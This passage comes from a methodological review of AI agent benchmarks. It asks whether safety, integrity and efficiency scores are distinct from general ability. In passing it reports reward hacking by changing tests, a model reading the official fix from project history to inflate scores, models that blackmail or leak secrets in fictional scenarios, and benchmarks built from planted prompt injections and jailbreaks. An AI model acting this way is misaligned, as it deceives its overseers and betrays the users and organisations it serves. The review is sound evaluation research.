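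A study of real outcomes would need many agents. For example, if a general index explained 36% of the variation in how often operators overrule agents, and a second factor explained another 4%, researchers would need about 120 agents for an 80% chance of detecting the second factor's contribution.

Companies also tend to deploy only agents that scored well, which makes benchmarks look less predictive than they are. If an index correlates at 0.60 with an outcome across all agents, but the deployed agents' scores are only half as spread out, the correlation among those agents would be about 0.35. To avoid this, a company could also give the same work to weaker agents and have people check the results before anyone relies on them.

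## Testing whether integrity is separate from ability

A second factor can improve predictions even if it has nothing to do with integrity. To test whether integrity is separate from ability, researchers need several measures of integrity and a separate measure of ability. The integrity measures might agree only because stronger models do better on all of them, in which case they are measuring ability. Agreement among models of equal ability would show that the measures have something else in common.

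### Holding ability fixed

The partial correlation that adjusts for release date can also adjust for ability. It then estimates how closely two integrity scores would agree among models of equal ability. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.50. If both correlate at 0.70 with ability, the adjusted correlation is (0.50 − 0.70²)/(1 − 0.70²), or 0.02, so ability explains nearly all the agreement. If both correlate at only 0.20 with ability, the adjusted correlation is 0.46/0.96, or 0.48, so nearly all the agreement remains.

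The adjustment for ability is only as good as the test used to measure it. Suppose two integrity scores share nothing except ability, and each correlates 0.70 with it, so they correlate 0.49 with each other. If the ability test has a reliability of 0.80, each score will correlate only 0.63 with the test, and the adjusted correlation will be about 0.16 instead of zero. Adjusting with a knowledge test that doesn't measure skill at using tools could leave a similar correlation, which someone might mistake for integrity.

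Cheating causes the opposite problem. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by changing the tests its code has to pass. This raises its measured ability and lowers its integrity, so the two can look opposed even if they are unrelated. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but inclined to pursue what an AI grader will reward instead of what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it illustrates why the ability score should come from tasks where cheating is difficult.

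### Safety scores that followed ability in 2024

In an earlier study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models an ability score, the first principal component of twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This component accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher was safer.

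| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests that use tricks to get past safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

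The ability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with one another on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked much like additional ability tests. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and claim that the model had become more truthful. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

They suggest that ETHICS scores rise with ability because the benchmark tests knowledge of morality, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. They also warn against relying on this distinction without checking the correlations.

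However, a negative correlation still means that integrity and ability are related. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI as having a low correlation with ability, but −0.50 is further from zero than their threshold of 0.40. With 26 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to −0.14. On these figures, more capable models tended to behave worse, and the sycophancy result shows the same tendency more strongly.

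The scoring formula can also turn a measure of honesty into a measure of ability. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated 0.96 with accuracy across the chat models, while another measure, root mean square calibration error, correlated only 0.20. The difference comes from an extra term in the Brier score. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a worse score of 0.24.

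Testing whether the safety benchmarks that diverge from ability have anything in common requires comparing them with one another on the same models. Comparing each one only with ability cannot show this.

### Four agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues made such a comparison in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026). They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety score for another. They ran each benchmark with its official code on up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations.

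| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What counts as safe | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label 571 records of agents' runs as safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Use tools whose output contains planted instructions (300 cases) | Not following the planted instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to 44 harmful tasks with several steps | Completing little or none of the harmful task | 19 |
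| AgentDojo | Do office work despite planted instructions (100 cases) | Keeping the attack from succeeding | 5 |

Five models are too few for a useful correlation, so AgentDojo contributes little to the results. To measure ability, Wang and colleagues gave every model the same 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, then averaged the standardised scores. Both benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning without tools.

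R-Judge's headline score turned out to be a poor measure of whether a model can recognise danger. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five showed some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

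Two of the other models had similar F1 scores despite making opposite kinds of errors, which shows how little F1 reveals about a model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B labelled nearly everything unsafe and recognised only 4% of the safe records, and its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but only about 55% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702.

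The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge looks like a test of ability. F1 correlated 0.76 with MMLU, and balanced accuracy, the average success rate on safe and unsafe records, correlated 0.71. Specificity, the success rate on safe records alone, correlated only 0.16. But a model could get perfect specificity by calling everything safe. The 0.16 may therefore mean that a model's knowledge is strongly related to its skill at spotting danger but only weakly related to how readily it labels records unsafe.

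Even the correlation between specificity and ability depends on who ran the ability test. When Wang and colleagues ran GPQA themselves on 20 models, the scores correlated 0.07 with specificity. They also list developers' published GPQA scores for 18 of those models, and with those scores the correlation works out to about 0.48. The two extra models may explain part of the gap, but differences in how developers run the test probably matter too.

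### Eighteen models in three orders

Eighteen models had scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows the models that came first or last on at least one of them, with R-Judge scored by specificity. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
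| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 (16th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.39 (14th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint 17th) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.58 (13th) | 0.78 (10th) | 0.24 (joint 17th) |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. The particular items in each benchmark are unlikely to explain this difference. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into halves, the halves ranked the models almost identically, with estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96. But each model ran each benchmark only once, so these estimates do not account for variation between runs.

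AgentHarm gives an agent that tries to do harm and fails the same credit as one that refuses, so a weak agent can look safe. This may partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's first place. On InjecAgent, the model produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and its score of 0.32 covers only those. The score would be 0.12 if every invalid case counted as a successful attack, or 0.74 if every one counted as safe.

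Wang and colleagues did not adjust the correlations between these three benchmarks for ability, but their table of 18 models allows a rough adjustment using the developers' GPQA scores.

| Pair of benchmarks | Rank correlation | Adjusted for GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.23 | −0.27 |

If one integrity trait strongly influenced all three scores, the adjusted correlations between them should all be clearly positive, but they average about zero. This fits several separate behaviours better than one shared trait, though a weak shared trait remains possible. With 18 models, even the correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true value from about −0.66 to 0.24.

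An early result from the same project shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. If the two scores were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still show a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

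### Comparing the scores with other behaviour

Wang and colleagues also took three measurements outside the four benchmarks: success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios, and how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three jailbreak prompts. The table gives rank correlations for 19 to 21 models, depending on the pair of measures.

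| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted for ability | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted for ability | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted for ability | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

More knowledgeable models completed more tasks but were, if anything, more likely to blackmail or leak. Across the 20 models with both results, the correlations of knowledge with task completion and with avoiding blackmail and leaks differed by 1.00 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48), so ability clearly related to the two outcomes differently in this group.

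The correlation of −0.44 is much less certain by itself, with an interval from −0.85 to 0.09. Wang and colleagues later added 19 newer models, and the correlation was −0.16 across all 40 models and 0.07 among the new ones. They planned these additions after seeing the first results, and the interval for the change in correlation includes zero. The safer conclusion is that knowledge does little to predict whether a model will blackmail or leak, rather than that it makes this behaviour more likely.

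None of the three safety scores had a detectable link with task success after adjustment for ability, but the sample is too small to show that safety and success are separate. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, and only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.40. The interval for the correlation between AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so a strong negative link is still possible. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.2 around zero would take nearly 100 models.

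The clearest link is the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks. Resampling whole organisations, to allow for similarities between models from the same developer, gave a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Replacing AgentHarm's score with a simple refusal rate, judged by a different model, gave a correlation of 0.67, so failed attempts at harm do not explain the result. A general habit of refusing does not explain it either, since AgentHarm scores had essentially no correlation (−0.01, with 17 models) with refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

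Missing data weaken the finding somewhat. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of values. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but for some combinations the interval included zero. Both tests also use OpenAI models as judges, so part of the correlation could come from how they are scored. Other judges gave very similar results on the jailbreak test (a correlation of 0.98), so a quirk of one judge is a less likely explanation.

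Campbell and Fiske would count the 0.72 correlation as convergent evidence, because both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. It supports a trait of refusing harmful requests that is partly distinct from knowledge, but not a general safety trait, since AgentHarm correlated only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

Differences between developers add to the evidence that these behaviours are more than by-products of ability. Wang and colleagues compared 33 models from seven organisations after adjusting for ability. Differences between organisations accounted for an estimated 34% or so of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Among models with similar ability scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Training choices are a plausible cause,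 but the comparison cannot rule out differences in abilities that MMLU and GPQA do not measure.

### Refusing harm, following rules and telling the truth

Refusing harmful tasks is a different behaviour from the integrity that Procedure-Aware Evaluation checks, and a developer could train a model to do one without the other. An agent that refuses every harmful task might still misquote a fare or claim to have made a booking it never made, while another might agree to write a phishing email and report each step accurately.

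The four audited benchmarks vary in how closely they measure integrity. InjecAgent and AgentDojo come fairly close to measuring rule-following, because an agent that obeys instructions planted in a web page has stopped obeying its user. But resisting such attacks also requires recognising them, which is partly a skill. R-Judge tests how well a model assesses other agents' conduct, and a model could do that well and still break rules itself. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will disobey a user who asks for something harmful. None of the four tests whether an agent reports truthfully on its own work.

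Avoiding blackmail and leaks is closer to a test of integrity, since a leak betrays the organisation that the agent works for, but how to categorise it is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues gave seven language models short descriptions of the tests and asked them to sort these by what they measure. When there were two categories, six of the seven models classed the blackmail and leak test as recognising risk. When a third category was added for task success, six of the seven classed it as blocking harm.

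The audit can therefore count as evidence against a single safety score, but it does not settle whether rule-following and truthfulness are part of the same construct. Studies of rule-following, such as ANCHOR and CRM-Agent-Bench, do not settle this either, because they did not also measure truthful reporting in the same agents.

Another possibility is that agents hardly differ in what they value. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 4,335 tasks that each put two values in conflict, and a language-model judge scored how far the agent's actions served each value. The models' average scores on one set of moral values ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27. In tasks based on a personality inventory, 13 of the 14 ranked honesty and humility among their two lowest priorities. If nearly every agent gives up honesty in the same situations, that is a serious problem for users,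 but an honesty score will do little to rank agents.

The narrow range may partly result from the design. When a task forces a choice between two values, serving one usually means neglecting the other, which pulls every model's average towards the middle. GPT-5.4 also showed different priorities when it answered multiple-choice questions than when it acted as an agent on the same items, so a questionnaire about honesty may be a poor substitute for observing what an agent does.

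### How often leading models guess

Some of the largest known differences in truthfulness between leading models concern guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. It reports how often a model is right, and it also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

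The guessing rate covers only questions that the model did not get right. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, answers 30 wrong and declines 20 has a guessing rate of 60% (30 of 50).

The next table combines guessing rates from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Intelligence Index is the firm's overall measure of ability, and the table's Index scores come from the November article.

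| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 57 | 55% |

These four models are within about five points of one another on the Index, but their guessing rates differ by up to 48 percentage points. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave another pair, Argon and GPT-6 Astra, the same Index score of 53. Argon's guessing rate was 4%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's at 51%. That was down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, so a developer can evidently change how often a model guesses without reducing its accuracy.

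AA-Omniscience is one of the Index's nine parts, though, so the Index is not an independent measure of ability. A model that guesses less gains points on the Index, so two models with equal Index scores may differ somewhat in their other abilities. A stricter comparison would leave AA-Omniscience out of the Index, or match models on their AA-Omniscience accuracy.

Low guessing rates occur at both ends of the ability scale. The three lowest on the AA-Omniscience page are for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort (4%), Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and LFM3-1.7B (8%), a very small model. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, so the rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model.

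Like specificity on R-Judge, the guessing rate rewards a model that always gives the same response. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Accuracy therefore has to appear beside the guessing rate, and merging the two into one score hides the difference between them again. AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%), so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so its guessing rate must be about 57%. A model that never guessed would need 67% accuracy to match Fable's net score.

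Each rate also tests restraint on a different set of questions, because it covers only those the model could not answer. For Fable 5.2, these are the hardest fifth, while a weak model is also tested on many easier questions. Comparing models on a fixed set of questions that none of them can answer would remove this difference.

Different measures with the same name can also give very different figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and then changed it to 2%, while Artificial Analysis found 51%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed its figure from 12.2% to 9.4%, while Artificial Analysis found 92%. Astra did better than its predecessor, Sol, on both measures, but a comparison of only two models is very weak convergent evidence.

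A wrong guess is not necessarily a lie, since a model may mistakenly believe it knows the answer. The guessing rate also concerns facts about the world, whereas an agent's integrity includes honesty about what it has just done. To test whether the two are related, researchers could compare a few dozen agents' guessing rates with how often they misreport their own actions, adjusting for accuracy on questions used in neither measure.

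## Testing whether efficiency is separate from ability

Changing one setting can make the same model cost several times as much to run, so it is hard to say how efficient the model itself is. Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks. It compared costs on the tasks a model solved at every effort level, so that extra successes would not affect the comparison. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on those tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. The largest increase for any model was 42-fold.

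Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much, because every call resends the growing record of the run to the model.

More effort often raises success, but only up to a point. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found that Kimi K3 solved 69.7% of tasks at low effort and 78.4% at high effort. Maximum effort used even more tokens but did not measurably improve the success rate.

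Higher effort can also raise scores without reflecting greater ability. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

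Retries also raise both cost and success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each $1 attempt and can test whether it has succeeded. If it makes up to three attempts, stopping once it succeeds, its success rate rises to 87.5% and its average cost to $1.75. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a ranking by accuracy alone does not show these extra attempts.

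### A trait or a condition of measurement

Researchers can treat efficiency as a trait and ask which agent costs least to run on the same tasks. Or they can treat cost as a condition of measurement, like an exam's time limit, and ask which agent succeeds most often on a given budget.

If efficiency is a trait, it belongs to a model at a particular effort setting in a particular scaffold. Two models with the same named setting are not necessarily comparable, because developers implement effort differently and one model's "high" may be another's "medium". Efficiency could still be a real trait, but different measures of it would have to agree, and agents would have to rank in roughly the same order on different sets of tasks.

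### Whether the measures agree

In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 203 life-science tasks, which range from finding defects in data to proposing hypotheses. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score | Tokens (millions) | Cost per task | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.1 | 9.86 | $0.69 | 1,369 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8 | 14.06 | $0.38 | 1,552 |
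| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 42.24 | $1.34 | 2,451 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.2 | 34.04 | $0.65 | 2,671 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.5 | 75.21 | $0.58 | 3,756 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.8 | 57.16 | $0.37 | 3,761 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4 | 59.30 | $0.44 | 3,365 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 2.88 | $0.05 | 747 |

The rank correlation between tokens and calls is 0.90, so these two could measure one trait. Between tokens and cost it is only 0.14, although with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.77. Prices explain much of the disagreement. GLM-5.3 used nearly twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 but cost less than half as much. Developers can also change prices at any time. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80%, which made it look five times as efficient without any change in its behaviour.

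Response time also ranks models differently from other measures of efficiency. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues found that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B had the shortest response time (5.86 seconds) but made the most tool calls per task (7.68). Nemotron Super 3 120B made the fewest calls (2.09), and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the fewest tokens. Response time depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is, as well as on the model.

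Waiting for an agent can matter more to a user than the price of running it. Sun and colleagues valued a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and estimated that waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of using GPT-5.6 Terra on a set of command-line tasks. That estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

Even two measures of token use can conflict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that removing links between agents can reduce the tokens they pass to one another but lengthen their prompts, which raises the total cost. *OfficePrism* (2026) cautions that each scaffold it tested counts steps and tokens in its own units, so comparisons between scaffolds are only approximate.

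Another approach is to measure waste instead of spending. Zeng and colleagues had a language model mark text and tool calls that an agent could have left out without losing useful work. The model marked about 18% of output tokens. To check these judgments, they deleted restatements and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and success went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, it removed 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success much more, to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas.

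The judge therefore seems good at finding repetition and padding. But the deletion experiments did not test detours (exploration that turned out to be unnecessary), which were the largest category of waste. The share of waste also varied more between benchmarks than between models, which limits its use for ranking models.

Waste and spending can also diverge. On tasks that Kimi K3 solved at both high and maximum effort, maximum effort cost 1.62 times as much, but the wasted share rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. Procedure-Aware Evaluation reports a similar conflict on retail tasks, where its judge rated the fastest models least efficient. So far, "efficiency" looks like at least three things: how much an agent does, what that costs, and how much of it is unnecessary.

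### Ratios that contain success

Many researchers combine cost and success in a ratio. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of its runs at $1 a run, and agent B in 50% at $0.50 a run. Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate gives the cost per success, which is $1.67 for A and $1.00 for B. *Taming Scylla* (2026), a framework for testing coding agents, uses cost per success as its main measure.

Cost per success cannot serve as a measure of efficiency separate from utility, because utility is part of it:

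log(cost per success) = log(cost per run) − log(success rate)

If cost per run and success rate were unrelated across agents and their logarithms had equal standard deviations, the logarithms of cost per success and success rate would correlate at −0.71. If the standard deviation were three times as large for log cost per run as for log success rate, the correlation would be −0.32. Neither correlation would indicate whether capable agents spend less per run.

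Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a related ratio, correct answers per 1,000 tokens, to compare 25 models on reasoning puzzles. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.63, and some of that comes from accuracy being in the ratio. They also split the ratio into its parts:

difference in log efficiency = difference in log completion rate + difference in log accuracy on completed answers − difference in log average length

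Separating the parts distinguishes wordy models from inaccurate ones. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy (0.76 and 0.75), but o4-mini used 6,232 tokens per answer while Gemini used 14,416. Nearly all of the 2.3-fold gap in efficiency therefore came from token use.

A ratio of points to tokens can also favor an agent that does too little. In the life-science tests, GPT-4.1 had the most points per million tokens (13.8, against 7.9 for GPT-6 Astra) but by far the lowest score. It ran no code on 20 of the 181 data-checking and analysis tasks.

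Cost per success does have one advantage. In the earlier retry example, it stays at $2.00 whether the agent gets one, two or three attempts, even though the number of attempts changes both cost and success rate. This holds only if each attempt has the same chance of success, and in practice an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. Cost per success is also a poor guide when a failure does harm or nobody can check the result.

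### Why failed runs distort the correlation

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* found that failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones. This difference alone can make cost and success correlate negatively across agents. If every agent spent $1.00 on a successful run and $1.54 on a failed one, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would average $1.11 a run, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would average $1.32. The rank correlation between cost and success across such agents would be −1, even though they all spend the same amount on runs with the same outcome.

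The effect is small compared with differences in price. The five highest-ranked agents on that leaderboard cost from $0.66 to $8.54 per task. The effect matters most when researchers compare agents that use the same model or have similar prices.

The number of actions an agent takes in a failed run depends partly on the allowance testers set. *DetourBench* (2026) counts agents' actions on tasks with a known shortest solution, and 95 of its 99 failed runs ended because the agent had used up its allowance. A larger allowance would have made many of those runs longer and might have turned some into successes.

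Counting only successful runs introduces the opposite bias. *M-Plan* (2026) points out that a weak agent may succeed only on easy tasks, which take few steps, and so look more efficient than a stronger one.

Difficulty also affects both cost and success. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) analysed 34 runs of a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The 20 hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt on average, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. A negative correlation between cost and success across tasks is therefore not evidence that spending causes failure.

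Repeating the same task with the same agent removes this problem. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

### Comparing agents on matched tasks

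The best evidence that token use is a trait comes from tasks on which all agents had the same result. Bai and colleagues found that eight models ranked in a consistent order by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved and on the 100 they all failed, so differences in success cannot explain the order. Failure raised token use by different amounts, from less than 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 to about 2 million for Kimi K2.

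*DetourBench* gives a smaller example, a task that all five models solved in all three repeats. The shortest solution took 15 actions, but the models' averages ranged from 17.0 to 21.7. Neither the best nor the worst model repeated an action, so the extra actions were unnecessary exploration. *DetourBench* selected tasks partly because they separated the models, so differences this large may not be typical.

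The order of models by token use also persists across kinds of work. Huang and colleagues ranked their eight models separately on eight kinds of life-science data and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. For tokens, W was 0.90 on data-checking tasks and 0.95 on analysis tasks, equivalent to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.94 between pairs of rankings. For measures of scientific judgment, W ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The high agreement on tokens is less surprising given that the heaviest-using model consumed 26 times as many as the lightest.

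Reasoning puzzles give a similar result. Kaiser and colleagues compared 14 models on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.34 for accuracy and 0.73 for tokens used relative to the work a task required.

Token use, then, seems to be a stable characteristic of a model with fixed settings. Whether it is separate from ability is less clear. None of these studies reports a rank correlation between cost and success across many agents, but the life-science table allows a rough calculation:

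| Rank correlation with score | All eight models | Without GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Tokens | −0.24 | −0.86 |

Better models tended to cost more but use fewer tokens, so the answer depends on whether efficiency is measured by cost or by tokens. It also depends heavily on GPT-4.1, an old model that did little work. With all eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation with ability is about −0.07 to 0.93 for cost and −0.81 to 0.56 for tokens, and both intervals include zero. A stronger test would measure several dozen agents' token use on tasks they all solve and their ability on different tasks.

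### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. (Hardy and colleagues' reliability analysis used a larger set of runs from the same leaderboard.)

Token use correlated positively with accuracy on six of the nine benchmarks. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, six or more would be positive by chance about one time in four. This is therefore weak evidence of a general relationship, and the life-science data showed the opposite relationship. The relationship may differ between tasks. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct teams of agents, accuracy generally rose with cost on mathematics but not on five other kinds of task.

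In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues say that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about 18 would be expected. For the Claude models, "high" effort allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result supports the claim that higher effort had no consistent benefit for those 2025 models, but not the claim that it reduced accuracy.

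Changing the scaffold can change the cost a lot. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the ninefold difference to the scaffold, but the models and their prices differ too. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* has a cleaner comparison, in which four scaffolds running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost between $3.78 and $8.54 a task.

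### Frontiers and fixed budgets

A cost-accuracy frontier, or Pareto frontier, keeps cost and success as separate measures. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both cost and success and better on one. The table applies this rule to the five highest-ranked agents on the Open Agent Leaderboard.

| Scaffold | Model | Success | Cost per task | Cost per success | On the frontier |
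|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 | Yes |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 | Yes |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 | Yes |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 | Yes |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 | No |

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter frontier, in which a buyer can divide tasks between agents at random. A buyer who sent 47% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and the rest to the Gemini agent would pay $4.36 a task and succeed 67.2% of the time. This mix beats both Smolagent and Claude Code, so only two agents remain on the frontier.

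On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the most expensive run was on this frontier for only one of nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model per token, was on it for seven. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and for three when they measured it in tokens.

Srinivasan and Menzies examined 35 steps between neighbouring agents on the frontiers of seven benchmarks and found that 27 were too small to distinguish from chance. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, the leading run cost $170.78, and a run costing $34.16 scored 14.6 percentage points lower. With only 48 tasks, this difference was not statistically significant, but that does not mean the two runs were equally good. On USACO, which has 307 tasks, all four steps were significant.

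To compare agents at a fixed budget, a tester sets a maximum cost and ranks only the agents that stay within it. In the table above, the Gemini agent ranks first at $1 a task, Smolagent at $5 and OpenAI Solo at $10. The tester should run each model at its best effort setting within the budget, choosing that setting on separate tasks so that luck does not favour models with more settings to try. Published cost columns sometimes contain errors, so recalculating costs from token counts at current prices is safer.

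A buyer may not need to test every agent on every task, which is expensive. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a method that tries all the agents on a few tasks, drops the worse half, and repeats. On the SWE-bench tasks, it usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, for 6.6% of the cost of full testing. Being statistically indistinguishable from the best is a lenient standard when so few differences are significant. With a quarter of the full testing budget, the method picked the highest-scoring agent 60.5% of the time, and its choices scored 1.4 percentage points below that agent on average.

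## Finding out why a ranking changed

Agents often change rank when a tester changes the budget, tasks, scaffold or metric. The benchmark may be invalid, or two metrics may measure different things, but luck, a software fault or uneven preparation can also reorder agents that differ in only one ability. A changed ranking therefore doesn't prove either of the first two explanations, though many people treat it as proof. The table lists the possible causes in the order a researcher should check them.

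| Possible cause | Check | Pattern that points to it |
|---|---|---|
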